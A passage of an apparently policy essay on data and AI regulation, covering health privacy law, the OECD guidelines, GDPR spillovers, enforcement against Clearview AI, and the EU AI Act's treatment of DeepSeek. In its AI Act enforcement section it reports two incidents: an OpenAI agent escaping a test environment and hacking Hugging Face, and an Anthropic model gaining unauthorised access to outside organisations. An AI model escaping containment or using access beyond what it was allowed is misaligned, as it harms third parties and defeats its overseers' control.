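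Europeans can still give OpenAI their health information while the product is withheld from them, for example by uploading a blood test to ordinary ChatGPT. They have stronger legal rights, but their uploads don't get the extra encryption that OpenAI gives to linked records.

### Whether sector rules still make sense

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is a good example of what a specialist regulator can do. It sent a warning letter to Whoop, a maker of fitness bands, over a feature that gives users information about their blood pressure. The FDA dropped the matter in June 2026 after Whoop changed the feature to meet the requirements for wellness devices, as Reuter (2026) reports in *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*. To decide whether such a feature is a wellness product or a medical device, officials need to know how people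 use blood pressure readings and what happens when the readings are wrong, which a general privacy regulator would rarely know.

Sector rules can also be exact, like HIPAA's 15-day deadline, and they exempt companies whose products pose little risk. If HIPAA applied to everyone who holds health information, a recipe site that stores users' nut allergies would need much of the same paperwork as a hospital. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, relied on a similar distinction in January when he announced that the agency would limit its regulation of software that supports healthy lifestyles, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps*.

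These arguments depend on being able to tell which products belong to the sector, and a general-purpose chatbot makes that difficult. The best evidence is OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT Health, which it first built as a separate space with extra protections. Among people who had access, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, such as when someone mentioned an allergy while planning dinner. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT use linked records in any conversation. If OpenAI could not keep health in a separate part of its own product, a law that applies only to health products will miss most of what people disclose.

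Medical device law has a related problem because it depends largely on what the maker intends a product to do. OpenAI says its health service is not for diagnosis or treatment, but the woman in Seattle may still ask whether her result means she has diabetes and act on the reply. One day before the July launch, a user sued OpenAI over allegedly dangerous health advice, Notebookcheck reported. Neither sector-specific nor general privacy law addresses harm from bad advice.

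HIPAA's detailed duties suit hospitals, and applying all of them to every chatbot would be expensive and often pointless. But the United States has no general federal privacy law for organizations HIPAA doesn't cover, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Axios. Washington State's approach seems the better model for chatbots, because health information triggers the duty to get consent wherever in the product a user mentions it. The law reaches many harmless businesses, but a recipe site that learns of a user's allergy could comply fairly cheaply by using that information only to choose recipes.

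## Data protection: from the OECD guidelines of 1980 to the GDPR and Clearview AI

Washington State protects health information regardless of who holds it, and many countries have horizontal laws that do the same for all personal data. By March 2025, 172 countries had a data privacy law (Greenleaf 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). Much of what these laws have in common appeared in the non-binding OECD guidelines of 1980. Data protection therefore provides the longest record of a non-binding norm becoming law, although the guidelines were only one of several causes.

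### Eight principles and no treaty

Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and at least six other European countries followed before the end of the decade. Computers had made it easy to combine records about people and send them abroad, so some of these laws let officials stop exports of personal data. American companies and officials suspected that European governments were using privacy to protect their own computer industries.

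The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), through which mostly rich market economies coordinate policy, took up the dispute. A group of government experts under the Australian judge Michael Kirby drafted the guidelines, and the OECD's Council adopted them on 23 September 1980. The IT Law Wiki traces the ideas in them to "fair information practices" in a 1973 report for the US government.

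IAPP's *OECD Guidelines* names the eight principles. The table's right-hand column gives the closest rules in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018.

| Principle | What an organisation should do | Closest rule in the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Collect data lawfully, fairly and within limits, where appropriate with the person's knowledge or consent | Lawfulness and fairness; data minimisation |
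| Data quality | Keep data relevant, accurate and up to date | Accuracy; data minimisation |
| Purpose specification | State the purpose by the time of collection | Purpose limitation |
| Use limitation | Use or disclose data for other purposes only with consent or legal authority | Purpose limitation; need for a legal ground |
| Security safeguards | Protect data against loss and unauthorised access | Security |
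| Openness | Be open about what data it holds, why, and who is responsible | Duty to inform people |
| Individual participation | Let people see and challenge data about themselves | Rights of access, correction and erasure |
| Accountability | Answer for following the other principles | Accountability |

European countries favoured general statutes with a special regulator, while the United States preferred separate laws for particular industries and voluntary rules elsewhere. A treaty would have forced governments to settle this disagreement, but guidelines let them leave it open. The United States could accept common principles only if they left its system alone, so the OECD (1980) recommended that members "take into account" the principles in their domestic legislation, without requiring them to set up a regulator. The preface to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines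 Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) adds that countries without a privacy law could use the principles as a basis for one.

The recommendation also served trade. Members agreed to try not to use privacy as a reason for "unjustified obstacles to transborder flows of personal data". Following the principles was a burden, but a government that did so could hope that other members would let data through. The OECD used the same non-binding form for its AI principles almost four decades later.

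### How the principles became law

The guidelines' influence is clearest in statutes that name them. Australia's Privacy Act 1988 cites the OECD recommendation in its preamble, and the stated aim of New Zealand's Privacy Act 1993 was to protect privacy "in general accordance with" it. In Canada, representatives of industry, consumers and government wrote the guidelines' principles into a voluntary national standard in 1996, and Parliament made that standard part of a binding law for businesses in 2000.

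More than a hundred US companies and trade associations publicly endorsed the OECD guidelines in the early 1980s, but Congress passed no general privacy law for businesses, and no one was responsible for checking whether the companies followed the guidelines. The companies seem to have complied only on paper, although there is little evidence about their actual practices.

In January 1981, four months after the OECD adopted its guidelines, the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU) opened a data protection treaty for signature. The treaty, known as Convention 108, contains very similar principles but binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe had already recommended such principles to its members in 1973 and 1974, and the two organisations drafted their texts side by side. European law therefore owes less to the OECD than the dates might suggest.

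The EU adopted its first general data protection law, a directive, in 1995, and lawmakers wrote in the preamble that it amplified the principles of Convention 108. The directive set out what member states' national laws had to achieve. It required an independent regulator in each country and restricted exports of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The GDPR replaced it in May 2018. It applies directly in every member state, with larger fines and a wider claim of jurisdiction over foreign companies. It also names accountability as a principle, as the 1980 OECD guidelines did but Convention 108 and the directive did not.

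The OECD first revised its guidelines in July 2013, after ministers asked it to assess them in light of new technology and markets. According to the OECD (2013), the role of personal data in economies and daily life had undergone a "profound change of scale". The revision added advice on matters such as telling people about security breaches but left the eight principles unchanged. By then, most of the principles' legal effect depended on national and European statutes.

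### Who deserves the credit

Countries have adopted data privacy laws at an average rate of 3.3 a year since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020, by Greenleaf's count. Twelve countries passed their first such law in 2023 or 2024, according to *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025). Greenleaf now considers changes to existing laws more important than new ones. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* counts 179 of 240 jurisdictions with such laws, slightly more than Greenleaf, but it uses a different list. Neither count measures whether anyone enforces the laws.

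The OECD says its guidelines have "influenced legislation and policy in OECD countries and beyond". Australia and New Zealand are examples of this influence, but the OECD is judging its own work, and the recent acceleration in data protection legislation came four decades after the guidelines. Nor can the guidelines' influence on a law be inferred from its principles, because the legislature could have taken the same principles from Convention 108 or the EU.

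A better test of European influence is to look for rules that appear in European law but not in the OECD guidelines. *The Influence of European Data Privacy Standards Outside Europe* (Greenleaf, 2012) checks laws outside Europe for ten such rules, including an independent regulator, limits on exports to countries with weak protection, and extra safeguards for sensitive data. On average, the laws contained about seven of the ten. Most legislatures had evidently used European models, though they may also have drawn on the OECD guidelines.

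A country may copy a European law without pressure from Europe. The EU's main means of pressure is the adequacy decision, a finding that another country protects personal data well enough for European companies to send data there without extra paperwork. CEPA, a think tank that maps GDPR-style laws, says these laws have spread because many countries share Europe's concerns and want data to keep flowing from Europe. The two motives are hard to separate, and they vary by country.

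Albania passed a law in December 2024 that is explicitly aligned with the GDPR, but it wants to join the EU, which would require it to adopt EU law anyway. Japan is a clearer case of trade pressure. To obtain its adequacy decision in 2019, Japan agreed to supplementary rules that give stronger protection to data transferred from the EU, but not to data that companies collect from people in Japan. In India, domestic demand mattered more. The Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy in 2017, in litigation over the national identity system, and Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023.

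The OECD guidelines probably had the most influence on the content of early laws outside Europe. Since 1995, European law seems to have been the stronger influence, because it gave countries a complete statute to copy and a commercial reason to copy it. Many countries would no doubt have regulated computerised records without either, as Sweden and others did before the OECD acted, but their laws would probably have been less alike.

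### The GDPR's claim on foreign companies

Article 3 of the GDPR covers companies mainly through what Mondaq's *EDPB Finalizes Guidance On GDPR Applicability Outside EU* describes as establishment and targeting. A company with an establishment in the EU, such as a subsidiary or branch, must follow the law when it uses personal data in connection with that establishment's activities, even if the computers are elsewhere. A company with no establishment in the EU must follow it if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people there or monitors their behaviour there. A website does not fall under the law merely because people in the EU can open it, but prices in euros or delivery to Germany would suggest that it targets them.

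Companies in the second group usually have to appoint a representative in the EU. Mondaq's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on the territorial scope* explains that regulators can send their demands through the representative but generally cannot make the representative pay for the company's violations. The arrangement therefore does little to help regulators collect fines.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, gave the Brussels effect its name in 2012 and developed the theory in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Five conditions have to hold before companies will apply an EU rule worldwide:

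- The EU's market is large enough that companies do not want to leave it.
- The EU has regulators able to write and enforce detailed rules.
- The EU chooses stricter rules than other large markets, so a product that satisfies it will usually be legal elsewhere.
- The rule concerns something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay in Europe when regulation tightens, whereas investors can take their money to another country.
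- Companies find it impossible or too expensive to make separate versions for separate markets.

These conditions explain the de facto effect, in which companies change their conduct abroad. This can lead to the de jure effect, in which other states copy the rule, because a company that already meets EU standards everywhere has a reason to ask its own government to impose them on its rivals.

The GDPR meets the first four conditions fairly well, but the last is doubtful for online services because a website can usually tell which visitors are in Europe. Companies made different choices in 2018. Microsoft extended the GDPR's main individual rights to its consumer customers worldwide. Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from contracts with its Irish subsidiary to contracts with its American parent, which took them outside the GDPR. The *Los Angeles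 Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers.

### What researchers have measured

Web tracking gives the best data on the de facto effect, because researchers can observe it from outside. When someone opens a page, the browser often contacts companies that supply advertisements, visitor statistics and other services, and can send them information about the visitor.

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) recorded contacts between more than 110,000 websites and outside suppliers, from 12 months before the GDPR took effect to six months after. These contacts fell substantially, even on websites that the GDPR did not legally bind. The reductions were larger on less popular sites and for contacts involving personal data.

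The change among sites outside the law's reach supports the Brussels effect, but the study could not show how those sites would have changed without the GDPR. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data broke two months before the law took effect and may have made website owners everywhere more cautious. Suppliers may also have changed their software for all customers at once, in which case a website in Brazil could have become less intrusive without its owner deciding anything. That would still be a spillover from European law, but a less deliberate one than Bradford's theory suggests.

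Van Eijk, Asghari and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of User Location on Cookie Notices*, found that the effect was weaker on some American sites. They visited 1,500 European, American and Canadian websites from locations in 18 countries and recorded which ones displayed a notice about cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors. For most kinds of site, the ending of the web address predicted the notice much better than the visitor's location did, so these sites seemed to follow one set of rules for everyone. Sites ending in .com were the exception and showed different notices inside and outside the EU. Notices are also a poor measure of privacy, since a site can display one and still track visitors as before.

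The reduction in tracking may not have lasted, and it favoured the largest suppliers. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed the suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, although an effect remained among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Peukert and colleagues also found that Google lost less business than its competitors and gained market share.

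The harm may have been greater for small app developers. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR and found that new app launches fell by half. Google was also tightening its store rules in those years, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Janssen and colleagues also estimate a long-run loss to consumers of about a third, but this depends on their model of how much people would have valued apps that nobody built.

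There is evidence of a de facto Brussels effect, but it is uneven. Companies seem to extend European rules abroad when a single version of a service is simpler to run, and to limit them to Europe when other users' data is worth more than that simplicity. The de jure effect is easier to document because other countries' statutes contain the copied rules.

### Clearview AI and seven European authorities

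Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in New York in 2017, shows what happens when a company has almost nothing to lose in Europe. Its software searches public web pages for pictures of faces and turns each face into numbers describing its features. A client, usually a police force or government agency, uploads a photo of an unknown person, and the system finds faces with similar numbers and shows where on the web they came from. The database held more than 60 billion images by May 2025, according to Vlačihová's article *60 miliard tváří* on the Czech site Lupa.cz.

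Most people in Clearview AI's database never dealt with the company. Regulators say it needed a legal ground to process their data, and that its business interest is not enough, especially for biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over 'Illegal Database'* (2024) quotes Clearview's reply that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and does nothing else that would make it subject to the GDPR.

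| Authority | Decision | Penalty | Orders and complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 2021 | None | Confirmed that the GDPR covers Clearview, in a case about a refused deletion |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Delete data and stop processing |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Delete UK residents' data; Clearview appealed |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Delete data and stop processing; delivery of the decision failed |
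| France | October 2022 | €20 million, then €5.2 million | Comply within two months; Clearview sent no proof |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data and appoint a representative |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end continuing violations, with further penalties |

The penalties from the four EU countries total €95.7 million. France's regulator imposed its second penalty because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*, although Fortune (2024) describes it as a fine for failing to pay the first. The second penalty covers 52 days at the set rate of €100,000 a day.

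Clearview does not appear to have paid any of this money. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) reports that French and Greek regulators could not get it to pay. Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations* says the company has refused to pay "except in limited cases" but does not identify any. According to noyb, the Austrian privacy group founded by Max Schrems, Clearview ignored the EU decisions and did not challenge them.

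Clearview also never appointed an EU representative. Austrian and Dutch regulators treated this as a separate violation, and Vlačihová notes that the lack of a representative makes it harder to deliver documents. The rule depends on some cooperation from the company, because a regulator can hardly appoint a useful representative for a company that refuses to communicate with it.

### The British appeals

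Clearview contested the British fine, and the courts have spent three years considering whether the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had the power to impose it. The question is difficult because Clearview supplies a tool that other people use. If a police officer in another country uploads a picture of a woman in Leeds, the officer may be monitoring her behaviour, but Clearview may only have stored her photo and returned a match.

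In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal overturned the fine against Clearview. According to IAPP's *UK First-tier Tribunal overturns ICO enforcement action against Clearview AI*, the judges held that Clearview did not itself monitor people, but that its work was related to its clients' monitoring, which in principle was enough to bring it under data protection law. However, they found that the work fell outside the law's scope because all the clients were foreign government or law enforcement bodies.

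The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal restored its authority in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). The judges read "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting, sorting and storing people's data for later profiling, even if no human is watching. They also held that the law covers a company whose processing is related to somebody else's monitoring. The exception for activities outside EU law applies only to those that member states have kept for themselves, so a private company cannot rely on it just because its customers are foreign police forces.

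This ruling settled only whether the ICO could act. The tribunal sent the case back for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the rules and whether the fine was justified. Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. It does not appear to have given judgment by early December. In *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, Crane (2026) expects wide interest among data protection lawyers.

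*Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the three questions before the court: whether Clearview monitors people itself, whether its processing relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the ICO in the case, argues that only states can claim state immunity. It says Clearview accepts that it would have no such protection if it did the monitoring itself. Rijo relied on Privacy International for the company's position because Clearview's written argument was not public.

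Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). This is probably because a photo rarely shows where someone lives, so Clearview might have to delete many other people's pictures to be sure of removing everyone in Britain. Its database would then meet Bradford's condition that a company cannot easily make separate versions, but the condition has no effect here because Clearview has no European sales to protect by complying.

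### Pursuing the directors

Since they could not reach the company itself, European authorities and campaigners turned to the people who run it. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* sets out the theory that directors are liable if they know the company is violating the GDPR, can stop it and consciously fail to do so. Clearview's directors could hardly claim ignorance after several earlier decisions against the company.

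In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties for violations, and Austria has done so for some. Unlike data protection regulators, prosecutors can act against individuals and use European procedures for cross-border crime. Executives could face prison if the case succeeds, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

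Personal liability could work where a fine did not, because a manager may want to visit Europe even if the company does no business there. It would still depend on such travel, since an American court might refuse to extradite someone for conduct that is legal where it took place. Prosecutors also do not have to bring charges when a complaint is filed. European governments may themselves be ambivalent about the technology. The Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) describes a proposal by Germany's governing parties to let federal police search for faces online, after journalists used a similar tool to help find a long-wanted terrorist suspect.

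### Why the same law moved TikTok and not Clearview

European regulators have imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, including €4.04 billion in Ireland, according to figures from the law firm DLA Piper cited in Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds*. Many large American and Chinese technology companies run their European business from Ireland, so they have staff, contracts and income within an EU regulator's reach. These totals are for fines imposed, and companies can delay payment for years by appealing.

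The Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 and ordered it to stop sending European users' data to China unless it made the transfers comply with EU law. TikTok went to court in Ireland, and the Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reports that the regulator is now reconsidering the ban. TikTok may still win part of its case. It argues under European law because it wants to keep its European users. A ban on data transfers could disrupt its service, whereas a similar order to Clearview has no immediate effect on that company's sales.

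Unlike 4chan, Clearview would lose very little if European internet providers blocked its website, because its customers are elsewhere and its software can copy European photos from computers in other countries. Raising the fine would not help either. Italy, Greece and France had each already imposed €20 million, the maximum for a company when 4% of its worldwide turnover is no more than that.

American courts are as unlikely to enforce these fines as Ofcom's. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, has looked for other ways to enforce the law abroad. A report for the EDPB (2024) examined enforcement of the GDPR outside Europe, particularly in the United States. The board then commissioned Kastlova's *Report on International Data Protection Enforcement Cooperation* (2025), which studies whether data protection authorities could learn from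 international cooperation in consumer protection and competition law. An agreement with American authorities would address Clearview's case more directly than another European fine, but those authorities would need legal powers to help and a reason to use them.

Law in the United States, where Clearview is based, has had more effect. Illinois requires companies to get consent before they collect people's biometric data, and lets individuals sue. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under that law by agreeing to stop offering its database to most private businesses nationwide. It later agreed to a separate class settlement that lawyers valued at more than $50 million. An appeals court has since rejected that deal, calling its benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Clearview negotiated with the Illinois plaintiffs because an American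 court could enforce a judgment against its bank accounts.

The GDPR has probably had some effect on Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. Unlike the company, the police could not ignore the decision. European forces now have good reason to avoid the service, which may partly explain why Clearview says it has no customers in the EU. Police elsewhere can still search its database for people living in Europe.

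## Models built elsewhere: the EU AI Act and DeepSeek

Clearview could ignore European regulators because it had no European business to protect. But most companies that build AI models want customers in Europe, and the EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, relies on that. The Chinese company DeepSeek is harder to regulate this way because people in Europe can either use its models through its app or website, or download the trained models and run them without its involvement.

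### Which foreign companies the Act covers

The Act distinguishes between a model, the trained network, and an AI system, a product built around a model, such as a chatbot. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, the Act applies to any provider that places a model or system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. This includes free models and systems, and the Act's preamble mentions direct downloads as one way to place a model on the market.

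The Act also covers foreign companies that supply or use an AI system if the system's output is used in the EU. Suppose a firm in Chicago scores job applications on its own computers for a client in Lyon. The firm has put no software on the European market, but the client uses the scores in France. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) calls this much broader than the GDPR's test of targeting or monitoring people in the EU. It also notes that the preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article itself does not require intention. The article's wording could therefore cover the Chicago firm even if it did not know that the client would use the scores in France.

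The output rule applies only to systems, so a foreign company that supplies just a model comes under the Act when it places that model on the EU market. It must first appoint a representative in the EU. Article 54, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires the representative to check the provider's technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

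This could give the AI Office early warning of a problem, which the GDPR's version of the duty does not. The warning still depends on the provider appointing a representative, which Clearview never did.

### Rules for models and rules for uses

Some of the Act's duties apply to makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

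Other duties depend on what people use AI for. A model that helps write a birthday poem is subject to few rules, but a system that uses the same model to rank job applicants is "high-risk". Such systems must keep activity logs and meet standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them would have begun. The dates below come mainly from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

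| Rules | Start date | Enforceable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, such as on harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI; labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on "nudification" systems | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses, such as in hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 | No |
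| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. These include the models that made DeepSeek famous.

The Commission can therefore act against an American or Chinese company over a new model, while a European employer that uses the model to reject applicants does not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems for another year. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to the employer.

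### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Act's duties for models are general, so the Commission had 13 independent experts write a more detailed voluntary code. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright and, for the most advanced models, safety and security. Euronews reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Anthropic is also on the European Commission's list of signatories.

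Meta refused to sign the code, saying it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest as "overreach", and that no Chinese company had signed.

A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the code. Article 53 lets companies rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A company that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta therefore has the same duties as Google, and xAI must find its own way to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Signatories have a small advantage if they are fined, because the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount.

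The code differs from most non-binding norms because the statute behind it still applies to companies that decline to sign. This gives companies a practical reason to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much they agree with the code.

Signatures are also poor evidence of compliance. Since August 2025, companies have had to publish summaries of their training data, but many provided only cursory information or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A year later, the Commission formally asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the required form or had not answered informal questions. It did not name them, so outsiders cannot compare signatories with companies that refused to sign.

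### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has used its new powers to demand information, but as of early December it does not appear to have fined a model provider or restricted a model. It can order changes, evaluate a model itself and, as a last resort, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents foreign providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The copyright questions went out in the same week as questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Those developers had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and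 how they monitor use after release. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second demand, and a company that ignores it can be fined.

The requests followed two incidents over the summer. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

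OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). The Commission itself had not named the two companies.

Both are large companies with European customers, so the Commission would probably have little trouble collecting a fine. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption puts the incidents outside the law's scope.

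The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. The phrase does not obviously apply to an agent that escapes by accident and breaks into another company's computers. The Commission would have a better case if the model was already on sale in Europe. The law may therefore be weakest before a model goes on sale, when it is least understood, even against companies that are easy to fine.

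### DeepSeek's dispute with Italy

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within days millions of people had downloaded its chatbot app. The Italian consumer group Altroconsumo complained to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. Under the GDPR, a company normally deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its European head office, which for many American companies is Ireland. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so, as Euroconsumers (2025) argued in the complaint, the Italian regulator could act on its own.

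On 28 January the Garante gave DeepSeek 20 days to say what personal data it collected, where the data came from, why and on what legal ground it used them, which country it stored them in, and how it informed users.

DeepSeek replied within two days that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from the app stores, and was not subject to the GDPR. The Garante found that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores, but that people in Italy could still open the website. New sign-ups were restricted, which DeepSeek blamed on cyberattacks. The Garante decided this was enough to show that DeepSeek was offering its service to people in Italy, so the GDPR applied and DeepSeek had to appoint an EU representative. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* sets out the reasoning.

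DeepSeek's argument that it did not operate in Italy because it had no office there was weak, since it had just launched a chatbot worldwide and had users in Italy. But an accessible website is not enough to make the GDPR apply, so the Garante would have had a stronger case if it had relied more on the app that DeepSeek had offered in Italian app stores until a few days earlier.

On 30 January, the day it received the reply, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation (Garante, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). According to datenschutz notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, the Garante also objected that DeepSeek stored data in China without the safeguards European law requires and that its privacy policy was only in English.

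The order, which news reports called a ban or a block, was addressed to DeepSeek rather than to Italian internet providers, so it did not by itself cut off the website. DeepSeek said it had removed the app before the order. The most visible change in Italy was therefore the company's own decision, though it came within two days of the regulator's questions.

DeepSeek was more cooperative with another Italian authority. In June 2025 the competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating whether DeepSeek adequately warned users that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case in January 2026 without a fine, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer and more immediate warnings.

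Adding a warning costs much less than moving data out of China, which may explain the difference. DeepSeek has also made changes for a privacy regulator in South Korea, where it suspended new downloads in February 2025, revised its privacy policy and returned to the app stores in April. Its first reply to the Garante is therefore a poor guide to how it treats foreign law in general.

### The app, the website and the downloaded model

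The Garante's order concerned personal data that people send to DeepSeek. Whether they send any depends on how they use the model.

| How someone in Italy uses the model | Where the conversation goes | Whom authorities can reach most easily |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's servers | Apple and Google, which can remove the app |
| DeepSeek's website | DeepSeek's servers | Internet providers, which can block the site |
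| Another company's service running the model | That company's servers | That company, if it does business in the EU |
| A copy on the user's own computer | Nowhere | The user |

A business can also connect its own product to DeepSeek's servers. If a shop in Milan builds a customer service chatbot this way, the shop is responsible for sending its customers' data to China, and the Garante can easily find the shop.

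R1 is an open-weight model, which means that DeepSeek published its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. Within two weeks Microsoft and the American search company Perplexity were running R1 on their own servers. Their users' questions did not go to China, so the Garante's main objection did not apply, and both companies could lose European business if they broke other rules.

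When someone runs a copy at home, no company receives the conversation, and the Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Running the model locally solves the privacy problem that started the Italian case, but it makes misuse harder to prevent. Nobody can block a request for help with a cyberattack, and the user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the Commission ordered a recall, the files might disappear from official download pages, but existing copies would keep working.

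The Act also asks less of companies that publish their models openly. They do not need to keep the technical documentation or appoint an EU representative, although they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. R1 probably did not meet the presumption. It was built on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers by six:

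6 × (37 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

That is about a third of the threshold, though the Commission can also classify a model below it as a systemic risk. The DeepSeek model that alarmed governments in January 2025 would therefore have had only light duties under the Act.

The Act also does not transfer DeepSeek's duties to an intermediary. The law firm Freshfields notes that importers and distributors have duties for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. A company that modifies a model can become responsible for it as a provider, but under the Commission's guidelines this generally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original training. Most companies that adapt a downloaded model use far less.

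These gaps matter because the best open-weight models trail the best public closed models by only months. If the Commission restricted a closed model because of what the model could do, people could probably download a similar open-weight model before long.

However, the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people will use them through a company that runs them. European authorities can regulate many of those companies. They cannot reach a smaller group of users, including well-funded criminals and foreign governments, who have the most reason to avoid supervision.

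### Whether the Act spread beyond Europe

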